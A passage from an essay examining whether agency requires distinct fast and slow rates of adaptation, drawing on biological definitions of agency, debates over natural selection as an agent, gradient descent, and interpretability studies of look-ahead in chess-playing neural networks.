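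dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The first two lines treat system and environment alike. The third adds that, over some interval T, the system changes some of those conditions, p. The diver does this in the moment of jumping, when a few muscle movements replace solid ground with free fall. Gravity does the rest, but the dive is still the diver's action. (What counts as a change in p, as opposed to an ordinary change in S or E, is partly the modeller's choice.)

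Their full definition describes an organisation that could meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. Such a network need not be alive, and habits or patterns of brain activity might form one.

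This definition involves several lengths of time but sets no ratio between them. The network must renew its processes before they run down, and a modulation lasts for an interval. There must also be some delay between a disturbance and its consequences for the system to be able to compensate. The definition does not require learning. "Adaptive" means that the modulation helps to maintain the system, whether or not the system gets better at modulating. A cell that tumbled more whenever its metabolism slowed would qualify even if it followed that rule unchanged for its whole life, and such a cell has no adaptation timescale and therefore no timescale gap.

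A gap between fast and slow adaptation is also not sufficient for agency under this definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimizes an externally imposed function should not serve as a model of agency, and a large gap in speed would not change that.

The two accounts also disagree about where agency comes from. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the modulation must emerge from the system as a whole. In their view, a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest, acts on the agent like an external constraint. Their model case is a bacterium whose metabolism influences its steering. Bich and colleagues count chemotaxis as regulation because the signalling pathway operates independently of metabolism. That independence would make a bacterium a worse example of agency for Barandiaran and colleagues. The disagreement may be partly one of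 emphasis, since a decoupled R still depends on C for its existence and must serve the whole cell. But Barandiaran and colleagues can hardly make a dedicated controller a condition of agency, given their suspicion of such controllers.

David Deamer, who studies how the first cells formed, suggested that molecules built inside a primitive membrane might have made it leakier. More nutrients would then have entered, allowing more of those molecules to form. Bich and colleagues classify this as dynamic stability because it has no decoupled regulator. Yet it fits the definition in *Defining Agency* fairly well, because the growth of the molecules and the entry of nutrients depend on each other, and together they change the system's exchange with the environment in a way that sustains the system. If Deamer's hypothetical droplet is a minimal agent, an agent doesn't need decoupling, let alone a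 large gap between rates. Many people would deny that the droplet is an agent, but they would need a stricter definition that excludes it for some reason other than its lack of distinct rates.

### A timescale for every process

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, offer a stricter definition centred on time. They begin by noting that a cell's parts act, decay and get replaced at different rates, so a diagram of which parts make which others leaves out something essential. For example, an enzyme has to work fast enough to affect its reaction and last long enough to be useful, and other processes must replace it in time.

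Their model of a cell contains five processes: fabrication (φ), which makes components; assembly (ψ), which puts them together; interpretation (θ), whose products assembly needs; sensing (α); and response (β). Each has a characteristic timescale, written τ, which is the lag before its output becomes available. They compare the timescales by subtraction:

Δ_φ = τ_φ − τ_ψ

Δ_ψ = τ_ψ − τ_θ

Δ_θ = τ_θ − τ_ψ

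Δ_α = τ_α − τ_ψ

Δ_β = τ_β − τ_ψ

They state that a system that produces its own working parts must have at least one positive difference and at least one negative difference. This requirement is meant to rule out a simple chain in which each process only waits for the one before it.

This condition is much weaker than the necessity claim it appears to formalize. The second and third differences are the same quantity with opposite signs, so any inequality between assembly and interpretation satisfies the condition, whatever the other three processes do. For example, if interpretation takes 11 minutes and each of the other processes takes 10, then Δ_ψ is −1 and Δ_θ is +1, and the condition holds. One of the definitions may be a mistake, but correcting it would not make the condition require a large gap, because the condition depends only on the signs of the differences. The timescales are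 also lags in operation, so this condition, like the one on regulation, does not compare two rates of adaptation.

López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think that distinct timescales produce agency by themselves. Without sensing and response, the processes in their model can still maintain one another at different rates, but López-Díaz and Gershenson call the resulting system autonomous, not fully an agent. (They arrange such conditions in a partial order, not on a single scale.) On their account, agency also requires anticipation. The system must maintain an internal organisation that it can revise, and that changes how it deals with its environment before the relevant future events occur.

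Different lags help with anticipation, because if all traces of the past vanished at once, nothing inside the system could bias what it does next. Methylation in bacteria is a modest example, since a cell that keeps swimming in the same direction because food has been increasing benefits only if the increase continues. It is less clear whether this is anticipation in the required sense, because the cell may only be reacting to a trend.

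To make the idea measurable, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose an anticipatory modulation index:

AMI = L(A | S, E, H, V) − L(A | S, E, H, V, I)

L is the error in predicting the system's action A. The first term is the error when A is predicted from the system's sensors S, environment E, history H and viability V, which tracks how well it is surviving. The second term is the error when the prediction also uses internal variables I that may encode future possibilities. If adding I reduces the error from 0.9 to 0.6, the index is 0.3. A stronger test is to disrupt I and see whether the system copes worse with new situations, while controlling for general damage.

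A positive index would not be enough to identify an agent, because a thermostat programmed to warm the house before dawn also has an internal setting that improves predictions of what it will do. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore combine several measures, including one for how much of the machinery linking signals to actions the system itself produces, on which a thermostat would score zero. They present the measures as a first step towards an experimental programme. Neither the index nor the measure of self-production requires the timescales to differ by any particular amount.

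### Does agency explain anything?

All of this assumes that "agent" refers to something real in organisms without minds. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) deny this in *Biological agency*. They mainly argue against the view that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

They argue that goal-directedness comes in two kinds, which leave nothing for a third kind to explain. One is adaptation, which is found in bacteria and ferns and explained by natural selection. The other is psychological, and is found in people, who can invent goals such as winning a game, and in few other species. Attributing goals without reference to selection is also arbitrary, because the same behaviour fits many goals. For example, if a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, one could just as easily say that its goal was to die.

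The idea of self-determination faces a separate problem. Researchers find causes by changing one thing and watching what else changes, but nobody can change a whole organism without changing its parts. Experiments can show that the protein CheY reverses a bacterium's flagellar motor, but they cannot show that the bacterium as a whole causes the reversal in addition to its parts.

DiFrisco and Gawne also use the lac operon as an example. They prefer to call the system multistable, meaning that it has more than one stable state and can switch between them, rather than say, as some biologists do, that a bacterium "chooses" between sugars. Convection patterns in a heated fluid are also multistable. If switching were enough for agency, they argue, it would be hard to deny agency to the fluid.

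The five requirements for regulation answer this last point, because a heated fluid does not build a separate part that detects a change and switches the fluid to a pattern that helps it persist. But DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the whole account of regulation and keep their conclusion. They note that theories of self-maintaining cells define agency through processes that we can explain without mentioning agency. That seems right about chemotaxis, since deleting the phrase "adaptive agency" from the account in *Biological regulation* would not change the explanation of how CheY turns the motor.

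In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that this misunderstands what the word is for. He treats agency as a phenomenon that needs explaining, not an alternative to mechanism or selection. Photosynthesis, too, is only molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, yet nobody concludes that biologists should drop the term. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare turns or when a hungry fox gives up. The aim of a theory of agency would be to find what such decisions have in common across species. Ball agrees that claims to go beyond mechanism would need strong evidence, but says that only some proponents of agency make them.

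López-Díaz and Gershenson reply differently, by offering conditions that experiments could show to be absent. For instance, researchers can interrupt a supposedly self-maintained part and see whether the system restores it. This meets the demand for testability in principle, but we don't yet know whether the measures predict anything that ordinary cell biology would miss.

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes two standards that help sort out this dispute: causal location and explanatory indispensability. The organisational theories do well on the first, since they can specify the parts and relations they refer to. They do less well on the second, for the reason DiFrisco and Gawne give. Ball's reply lowers the second standard, because a phenomenon can be worth naming even if the name explains nothing by itself.

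The necessity claim requires only that agency be a phenomenon in Ball's sense, so that one could ask whether distinct rates always accompany it. But these theories disagree about which systems to check. They differ over whether Deamer's droplet would count as an agent, and over whether a bacterium's steering should depend on its metabolism or be independent of it. Biologists can still study the effect of rates without resolving this disagreement. For example, they could speed up methylation in a bacterium until it kept pace with the signal to the motor, and see how well the cell still found food.

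## Evolution as a slow process that may not be an agent

However fast its methylation ran, a bacterium would still be on the fast side of a much wider gap. Natural selection, in which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common, built the bacterium's signalling pathway over a great many generations. The sufficiency claim treats the processes on both sides of a large gap as agents, so it needs an agent on this slow side too. The argument that there isn't one is short:

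1. Natural selection shapes animals that learn, so the two processes are nested.
2. Selection is usually far slower than learning. In guppies the ratio is roughly 1,800.
3. Natural selection is not an agent.
4. So a large gap does not make the processes on both sides of it agents.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Selection can also be fast, as it is among immune cells in one body, but the argument relies only on the slow cases. If the third step is also right, the sufficiency claim is false as stated.

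If evolution is not an agent, a weaker version of the claim could still be true, in which a large gap makes only the fast process an agent. The necessity claim could also still be true, because it does not require the slow process to be an agent. The evidence claim would weaken somewhat. For every learning animal, the slow process is selection, so at most half of the processes in those pairs would be agents. That could still be a higher share than among pairs without a gap.

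### Goals in organisms and goals in selection

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes two types of agential thinking that are easy to confuse. Type 1 treats an evolved thing, usually an organism, as if it were trying to achieve a goal. For instance, a biologist might say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Type 2 treats selection itself as if it were trying to achieve something, as Darwin did when he described it as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world. In an interview for Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha defends type 1 in certain cases and largely rejects type 2.

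Defending the first does not require rats to have such thoughts. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that biologists attribute functions to single traits but goals to whole organisms. Attributing a goal to an organism therefore assumes that its traits evolved to serve one overall end, its fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing). Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. It requires that the organism's goals fit together and that its behaviour further them.

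Some organisms partly fail the test. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, which harms the fly but helps that X chromosome to spread. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where it may be eaten by a sheep. The fluke needs to be inside a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climbing serves the parasite, although the ant still forages for its own benefit. A biologist who assumed that either animal had a single goal would misunderstand it. But most organisms suppress such conflicts well, so Okasha thinks that describing them as agents picks out a real pattern, even where the description is a metaphor.

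The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity comes in degrees. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from making pollen. Plants inherit mitochondria only from the mother, so pollen doesn't pass those genes on. Okasha treats this male sterility as a goal of the genes and not of the plant. Wilson replies that one could just as well say the plant tolerates the sterility, since people with conflicting goals are still agents.

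That is a fair objection to using unity as a strict threshold, but it does little to support the idea that selection is an agent. In the fruit fly, selection among chromosomes favours the sperm-killing X, while selection among flies favours males without it. If selection were a single agent, it would be working both for and against the same chromosome.

Okasha's own objection is that describing selection as having goals makes the simplest kind of selection look typical, when real populations almost never meet its conditions. In this simplest kind, a few variants compete in a fixed environment, and each one's success doesn't depend on how common the others are. The best variant then takes over and the population's mean fitness rises to a maximum, so it's natural to say that selection was pursuing high mean fitness. According to Wilson, Okasha's book concludes that no theory justifies the general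 claim that selection maximizes fitness, and that biologists who expect well-adapted traits must rely on evidence instead.

### Selection that makes a population worse off

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how badly the general claim can fail. Two animals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. The table shows the first animal's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
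| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that animals meet at random, that the payoff is the number of offspring, and that offspring behave as their parents did. If x is the share of cooperators, the mean payoffs are:

Cooperators: 3x

Defectors: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Whole population: x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

When 90% of the population are cooperators, a cooperator has 2.7 offspring on average and a defector has 4.6, so the population mean is 2.89. Cooperators therefore make up 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or 84%, of the next generation. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

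| Generation | Cooperators | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Defectors have a fitness advantage of 1 + x over cooperators, whatever the cooperators' share x, so cooperators dwindle towards zero and mean fitness falls to 1. Because mean fitness increases with x all the way from 0 to 1, selection takes the population to the mix with the lowest mean fitness, the opposite of what it would do if it were maximizing mean fitness.

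People fail at their goals too, so failure alone doesn't rule out an agent. But someone pursuing a goal usually tries to get round an obstacle. Okasha describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's influential account, in which a goal-directed system can reach its goal by several routes and adjusts when something disturbs it. Nothing in selection adjusts for the effect of random meetings. Suppose instead that 60% of meetings are between animals of the same type and the rest are random. Cooperators then leave more offspring than defectors at every value of x, and the mean rises to 3. Selection works by the same rule in both populations, and only the pattern of meetings determines whether the mean rises or falls.

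The example rules out only one goal. Selection might have another, such as spreading whichever type leaves the most offspring, but it could never fail at that, because spreading such types is what selection is. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also reaches its endpoint reliably, and Okasha notes that philosophers have struggled to define goal-directedness in a way that excludes marbles.

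There also isn't always a hidden quantity that selection increases. Three types can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Type B can take over a population of A, C can take over B, and A can take over C. After three takeovers the population is back where it began, so no score that depends only on its make-up could have risen every time. Economists usually require that a rational agent's preferences not run in circles like this.

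The prisoner's dilemma is not evidence against treating individual animals as agents. Each defector gets more than it would by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so the animals can seem to pursue their own fitness skilfully even as mean fitness collapses. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the evolutionary biologist Gardner (2019) defends treating organisms as agents because doing so yields predictions. Gardner argues that a central theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its aim. When relatives interact, the aim becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives. A social group qualifies as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. This is a serious defence of agents in evolution, but all of its agents are things that evolve, so it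 doesn't support treating the slow process of evolution itself as an agent.

### Mother Nature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), which collects reviews of a book of the same name by another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, along with his replies. Dennett recommends applying the intentional stance to people, animals and computers, and "even to evolutionary processes". This means treating something as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. Godfrey-Smith complains that such talk mixes the literal with the metaphorical. Dennett calls the mixture "a feature, not a bug", because he sees no principled line between real beliefs and as-if ones.

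Dennett often calls selection "Mother Nature" and credits her with reasons that animals cannot grasp. Some ants, for example, keep their nest clean by reacting to a chemical, although they have no concept of death or hygiene. Dennett says Mother Nature recognized the value of this behaviour, and adds that this means nobody recognized it.

That sounds like agreement with step 3, but Dennett would probably reject the question of whether Mother Nature is *really* an agent. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* explains that Dennett thinks we interpret both human and natural design through the intentional stance, which always leaves some freedom in how to read a purpose. On this view, selection could count as an agent whenever it helps to think of it as one. That does little to support the sufficiency claim, because the usefulness of the stance has no obvious connection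 with a gap in speed. The stance also works for a hand-written chess program that never adapts.

Godfrey-Smith's objection is known as "Darwinian paranoia", a phrase borrowed from Richard Francis for the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by "reasons, plots, and strategies". Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, quotes the relevant passages of the book. Godfrey-Smith argues there that talk of agents draws on mental habits we use to deal with other people and find hard to switch off. An agenda feels like an explanation, so we become reluctant to settle for a list of causes. Veit adds a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed adults a film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a square. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions. If people see agents even in triangles, the fact that selection also seems like an agent to us is weak evidence that it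 is one.

In the reply to Dennett, Godfrey-Smith explains that the target is the picture of evolution as a contest between underlying agents, such as genes, that last while bodies come and go, not selection or adaptation. Altruism, for example, can survive if its benefits fall mostly on those likely to pass it on, as in the population in which 60% of meetings were between animals of the same type. The agential version adds a selfish beneficiary that persists and collects the benefits. Godfrey-Smith argues that altruism can survive without one, and the calculation for that population needed only payoffs and frequencies.

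Godfrey-Smith also argues, in a passage Veit quotes, that anything pursuing a goal over a long period has to persist, at least as copies, because otherwise it can neither reach the goal nor miss it. If a goal takes ten thousand generations to achieve, something has to hold it for all that time, but the members of the population keep being replaced. A gene sequence might last that long, but then the candidate for an agent would be the gene rather than selection.

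Dennett was not persuaded. He expected Godfrey-Smith to produce embarrassing cases in which talk of agents had misled biologists, and found none in the book. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith himself wrote of activities that a higher level "suppressed" and of individuals that "prevent" others from reproducing. Godfrey-Smith replied that most of this is ordinary causal language, but conceded two of the examples. He also conceded that no general argument can defeat a method that works. Judging the method would require a tally of its good and bad results, which the book does not contain.

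David Queller, an evolutionary biologist who also reviewed the book, gives an example of how thinking of a gene as an agent can help. Suppose a gene gives a full sibling one more offspring but a half-sibling three fewer. If one imagines the gene trying to spread copies of itself, each offspring counts in proportion to relatedness, and the sum is ½ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = −¼, so selection will not favour the gene. This reasoning takes seconds, whereas a full genetic model would take much longer.

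Veit adds an example to the bad side. Some *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Mutants that make no glue get the oxygen anyway, and as they multiply, the mat falls apart. Biologists called them cheats, which suggested that a successful group would get rid of them. But cheats can also leave a failing mat and start new ones. Hammerschmidt and colleagues found in 2014 that groups whose life cycle included cheats achieved higher fitness than groups that purged them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" made it harder to see that these mutants could help a group, which is plausible but difficult to prove.

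Both results concern agents inside an evolving population, so neither settles whether selection itself is an agent. Von Bülow's objection in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (2014) is more relevant. He agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description misses real patterns in selection, but he points out that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs don't help us predict anything. To predict what a traveller will do, we may need to know both that she wants to catch the ten o'clock train and that she wrongly believes it leaves at eleven. Selection has nothing like the mistaken belief. Once we know how many offspring each type leaves, we can work out the next generation, so we don't need the half of the intentional stance that attributes beliefs.

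### Can evolution learn?

Selection would look more like an agent if it could learn, and there is a respectable case that it can. Watson and Szathmáry argue for this view, and the multilevel theory of Vanchurin and colleagues builds it in from the start. The simplest version of the case is mathematical. If p is the share of a type in one generation, w its number of offspring and w̄ the population's mean, then its share in the next generation is

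p′ = p × w / w̄

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has the same form:

P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the new evidence. Suppose half the plants in a field are of a type suited to drought and half are of a type suited to rain. In a dry year the first type leaves four times as many seedlings as the second, so its share rises to 80%. After another dry year it reaches 94%. Now suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that the climate is equally likely to be dry or wet, and that a dry year is four times as likely in a dry climate as in a wet one. After the same two years, the forecaster's probability that the climate is dry would also rise to 80% and then 94%. The mix of plants in the field therefore stores information about past weather.

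This is a limited kind of learning, since it only records which existing types did well. A better learner can generalise to conditions it has never met. Kouvaris and colleagues (2017) used simulations to test whether evolution can do this.

An invented example shows how a process without foresight could generalise. Suppose that the best leg length for an animal keeps changing, and that animals with uneven legs leave no young. In one lineage a separate gene controls each leg, and a mutation that lengthens a given leg occurs once in 10,000 births. A longer matching pair needs two mutations at once, which happens about once in 100 million births. In another lineage one gene controls both legs, so a longer pair arises once in 10,000 births. The second lineage adapts sooner each time the best length changes, so it is more likely to survive. It can also adapt quickly to a length that none of its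 ancestors needed, because the shared gene reflects what all the past conditions had in common, the need for even legs. If conditions ever favoured uneven legs, the shared gene would be a handicap, just as a rule learned from old data fails when the pattern changes.

Godfrey-Smith accepts the mechanism behind the claim that evolution learns. He writes in his book that selection can reshape a population in ways that make particular new variants more likely to arise. So one can reject the idea of Mother Nature as an agent and still hold that evolution learns.

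Even so, good generalisation would not make evolution an agent. A program that fits a line to house prices generalises when it estimates the price of a house that was not in its data, and nobody calls the line an agent. The equation for p′ is also the one under which the cooperators died out. A population can follow it perfectly, and in that sense learn perfectly, while every generation leaves fewer offspring than the last.

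Okasha distinguishes four senses of "agent" in the *Big Biology* interview. The most demanding requires a mental representation of a goal, which selection lacks. Economists require only consistent choices, but selection need not meet even that requirement, as the three types that beat one another in a circle show. AI researchers often count anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them, including a thermostat. The most minimal sense requires only that a thing does something, as when a rat moves its own paw rather than having a scientist move it. Evolution might qualify in the last two senses, because populations change in response to their surroundings. But it's unclear what does the sensing, apart from the animals that live or die.

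*Selection vs Control* gives some support to the idea that evolution acts in the world. Demski considers whether selection processes might be those that run offline, where only the final result matters, and control processes those that run online, where every step counts. Evolution doesn't fit this division. Demski regards it as obviously a selection process, but it seems to run online, because its trials are living animals and can't be taken back as a chess program's imagined moves can.

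Earlier steps in evolution also affect later ones, unlike in Demski's typical selection process, where the quality of an option does not depend on what the process tried before. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defector leaves 4.6 offspring when cooperators are common but only about 1 when they have nearly vanished. A population can also change its surroundings, as when a herd eats all the soft grass and leaves tougher plants behind, which may favour animals with stronger teeth. In effect, evolution runs in a closed loop, in which changes in the population alter its conditions and the new conditions change the population further.

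A closed loop isn't enough for agency, though. A forest fire also can't undo its effects, and what it burns now determines what it can burn next, but it isn't an agent.

### An objective without a world

Gradient descent has the opposite combination of features. It has the definite objective that selection lacks, because engineers specify the error it should reduce. Suppose a programmer writes down the formula for the mean payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 + 3x − x², and uses the procedure to increase it by adjusting x. At x = 0.9 the slope is 3 − 2x = 1.2. With a step size of 0.05, x moves to 0.96 and then reaches its limit of 1, where everyone cooperates and the mean is 3. Selection, starting from the same mix, moved x to 0, where everyone defects.

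The lack of a definite objective doesn't seem to be the only thing that keeps selection from being an agent. Gradient descent has a definite objective, yet even Hubinger and colleagues, who count it as an optimizer, do not think of it as an intelligent agent. Its feedback is often rough, because each step usually uses only a small sample of the data, but this can't be what disqualifies it. Animals also learn from rough feedback, and Demski still places gradient descent firmly among selection processes.

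A more likely reason is that gradient descent neither senses nor acts on a world of its own. When it trains a network on a fixed collection of text, its steps change the weights but not the text that comes next. By contrast, a network that learns by playing a game produces its own data, so a change to its weights affects what it encounters later. Even then, the network makes the moves, and gradient descent only adjusts the network.

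Evolution and gradient descent differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove which feature matters. It's better to take one procedure and change a single thing about it. Suppose that a room is at 10 degrees without heating and that each unit of heater power p adds one degree, so its temperature is T = 10 + p. The objective is to minimize (T − 20)². With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent gives

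p_new = p − 0.5 (T − 20)

If the heater is off at the start, the temperature goes from 10 degrees to 15, 17.5, 18.75, and so on towards 20. If someone then opens a window and the room cools by five degrees, the power rises until the room is back at 20. The procedure now makes the kind of adjustment that Nagel's account requires and that selection did not make in the prisoner's dilemma.

If we disconnect the heater and replace the thermometer with a recording of old temperatures, the program still applies the same rule at the same rate, but p no longer warms anything, and nothing the program does affects the next reading. p has become a running total, like the odometer. In the broad sense of "agent" that covers thermostats, the connected version is an agent and the disconnected one hardly is, although someone who requires a mental representation of a goal would exclude both. The two versions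 have the same timescales, and neither has a gap between fast and slow adaptation, because a person wrote the rule and no slower process was adapting it.

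## Fixed policies that respond fast without adapting

A person wrote the heater's rule, but a slow process could have produced a similar one. Evolution builds reflexes, and training builds networks that engineers then run without further changes. The result is a fixed policy, a rule from inputs to actions that stays the same while in use. Like a pocket calculator, a fixed policy reacts to inputs but doesn't adapt. It is easy to mistake for the fast half of a nested pair of learners because it can respond within milliseconds and still be the product of a slow process.

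If some fixed policies are agents, agency doesn't require adaptation, which counts against the claim that it requires a gap between fast and slow adaptation. If other fixed policies are not agents, responding fast and being made by a slow process are not enough for agency.

### From bottle caps to chess programs

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski asks when a powerful controller becomes an agent and gives five examples, ordered roughly from least to most agent-like. The table adds a rough response time for each.

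| System | What it adds | Typical time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Nothing yet: it has no sensors and no means of acting | Does not respond |
| Thermostat | A sensor, a switch and a rule for correcting deviations | Seconds to minutes |
| Plant | Many sensors and responses, which together achieve complicated goals | Minutes to days |
| Guided missile | A simple model of the world, used to track a target | A fraction of a second |
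| Chess program | A search through possible moves that evaluates each one | Seconds to minutes |

Response time has no consistent relation to how agent-like a system is. A plant responds more slowly than a thermostat, and a chess program more slowly than a missile, but the slower system in each pair is more agent-like.

Some of these systems do need to respond quickly, but for a different reason. A missile that took a minute to correct its course would miss because its target moves, whereas a chess program on a computer half as fast would choose the same moves if it had twice as long for each. A controller has to keep up with whatever it controls, regardless of how long it took to design.

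Slow optimization produced all of these systems, so it doesn't separate the agents from the rest either. Evolution shaped plants, and engineers designed the other four. Even the bottle cap, which hardly anyone would call an agent, came from slow optimization. Hubinger and colleagues credit its success to the person who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle.

### Does an agent have to search?

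Hubinger and colleagues count the chess program as an optimizer because it searches internally, and they exclude systems that don't. They require search because an observer can always find some objective that a system's behaviour maximizes. A bottle cap, for instance, perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. That objective is useless because an observer has to know what the cap will do before stating it. A system that searches for actions that score well on an internal objective is more likely to push the world in one consistent direction.

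This argument works against the bottle cap but less well against the missile. Demski, who is unsure how real missiles work, supposes that a missile calculates its course from formulas and never compares alternatives. Yet one can state its objective in advance as "reach the source of heat" and use it to predict what the missile will do when its target turns. A system can therefore have an informative objective without searching.

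The line between searching and steering also depends on how hard it is to evaluate an option. If evaluation takes almost no effort, a program can check every option and output the best, but if it is impossibly hard, the program has to commit to one option and make it a good one, as a missile does. Most search programs fall between these extremes. Demski points out that they also do some steering, since each evaluation uses time the program can't get back and it has to choose well what to check next.

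Hubinger and colleagues were defining optimizers, not agents, and drawing the line at search makes sense for that purpose. A system that searches can do things its maker never selected for, as when humans, who were produced by evolution, build computers. Demski agrees that planned deception would have to come from a system that plans, but warns that a powerful controller without search could still do severe damage if it steered towards the wrong target. Demski also holds that a system can be agent-like without search. For the question of agency, this view seems more plausible, since the alternative implies that a missile following a plane is no more an agent than a bottle cap.

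Bacteria are a good test case because people disagree about whether a bacterium that swims towards sugar is an optimizer. One can argue that it isn't, and that evolution did all the optimizing. But the bacterium measures changes in the sugar concentration and steers by them, so in a sense it tries out directions and evaluates them. A bubble in boiling water, which nobody calls an optimizer, also moves steadily in one direction, grows and divides, but it doesn't measure anything.

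The bacterium, however, tries directions by swimming in them, one at a time, and it can't undo a trial. As far as anyone knows, nothing inside it represents a direction it hasn't tried. It therefore doesn't meet the narrow definition of an optimizer, though it does meet a broad one that includes controllers. Both classifications would stay the same if the cell did everything ten times faster. Its policy isn't strictly fixed, because its receptors readjust, but the rule by which they readjust can stay the same for life.

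### Planning without learning

Calling something a "fast policy" blurs two separate questions: whether it adapts while in use, and whether it plans. All four combinations exist.

| | Does not plan | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Does not adapt in use | Thermostat | Chess engine with fixed weights |
| Adapts in use | Habituating reflex | Person learning chess |

The chess engine is the difficult case for the necessity claim. Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, combines a trained network with a search procedure that programmers wrote. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move and predicts the result of the game. The search explores the moves the network rates highly, applies the network to the positions they lead to, and spends more effort on lines that turn out well. The engine then plays the move it explored most. The network acquired its weights in training,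 and they stay fixed during a match. So a slow process shaped the engine, which plans but does not learn while it plays.

A defender of the necessity claim could reply that training shaped only the network's initial evaluations, while people wrote the planning code. On this view, the engine is like a planning program written by hand, to which the claim does not apply. A better counterexample would be a network that learned to plan during training. Several teams have looked for learned planning in networks that play games.

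### Strong play as evidence

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without searching through future positions. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained transformer networks to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but its rating against other programs was 2299.

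The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that ran 400 simulated lines of play before each move, solved 95.6%. The network scored almost the same with no procedure for searching ahead, so a puzzle score can't show whether a system plans.

The description "without search" also needs a qualification, because the system did search one move deep. It ran its network separately on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and played the one with the highest predicted value. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that output a move directly in a single pass. In a comparison of smaller networks, this version solved 65.7% of puzzles, while the version that scored each move solved 83.3%. Much of the difference seems to come from the amount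 of training data, because each position provides only one best move to learn from but many scored moves.

One weakness suggests that the system did not follow a plan from one move to the next. When it was winning easily, several moves could tie for the top score, and it sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any of them. The team had to use Stockfish to break some of these ties. This weakness does not show whether the network looks ahead within a single pass.

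The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela engine. These ratings aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its search procedure, so it chose each move in one pass. The network has a separate set of activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each of the 64 squares. The team chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not.

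Their main method works as follows:

1. Run the network on a puzzle.
2. Run it again on a slightly altered position in which a different move is best.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations for one square with those from the second run.
4. Measure how much less likely the network now is to choose the right move.

A large drop means that the square held information the network needed. The important squares included the one where the player would move a piece on their *next* turn, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

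The team also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the player's next move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe shows only that the activations contain this information, but the replacement experiment shows that the network uses it. Strong play would not have been enough to show either of these things, because a large collection of rules of thumb might pick the same moves.

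Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead along one line, but not whether it compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this with 609 puzzles in which the network gave two moves roughly equal chances. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if the two lines compete. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. But Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

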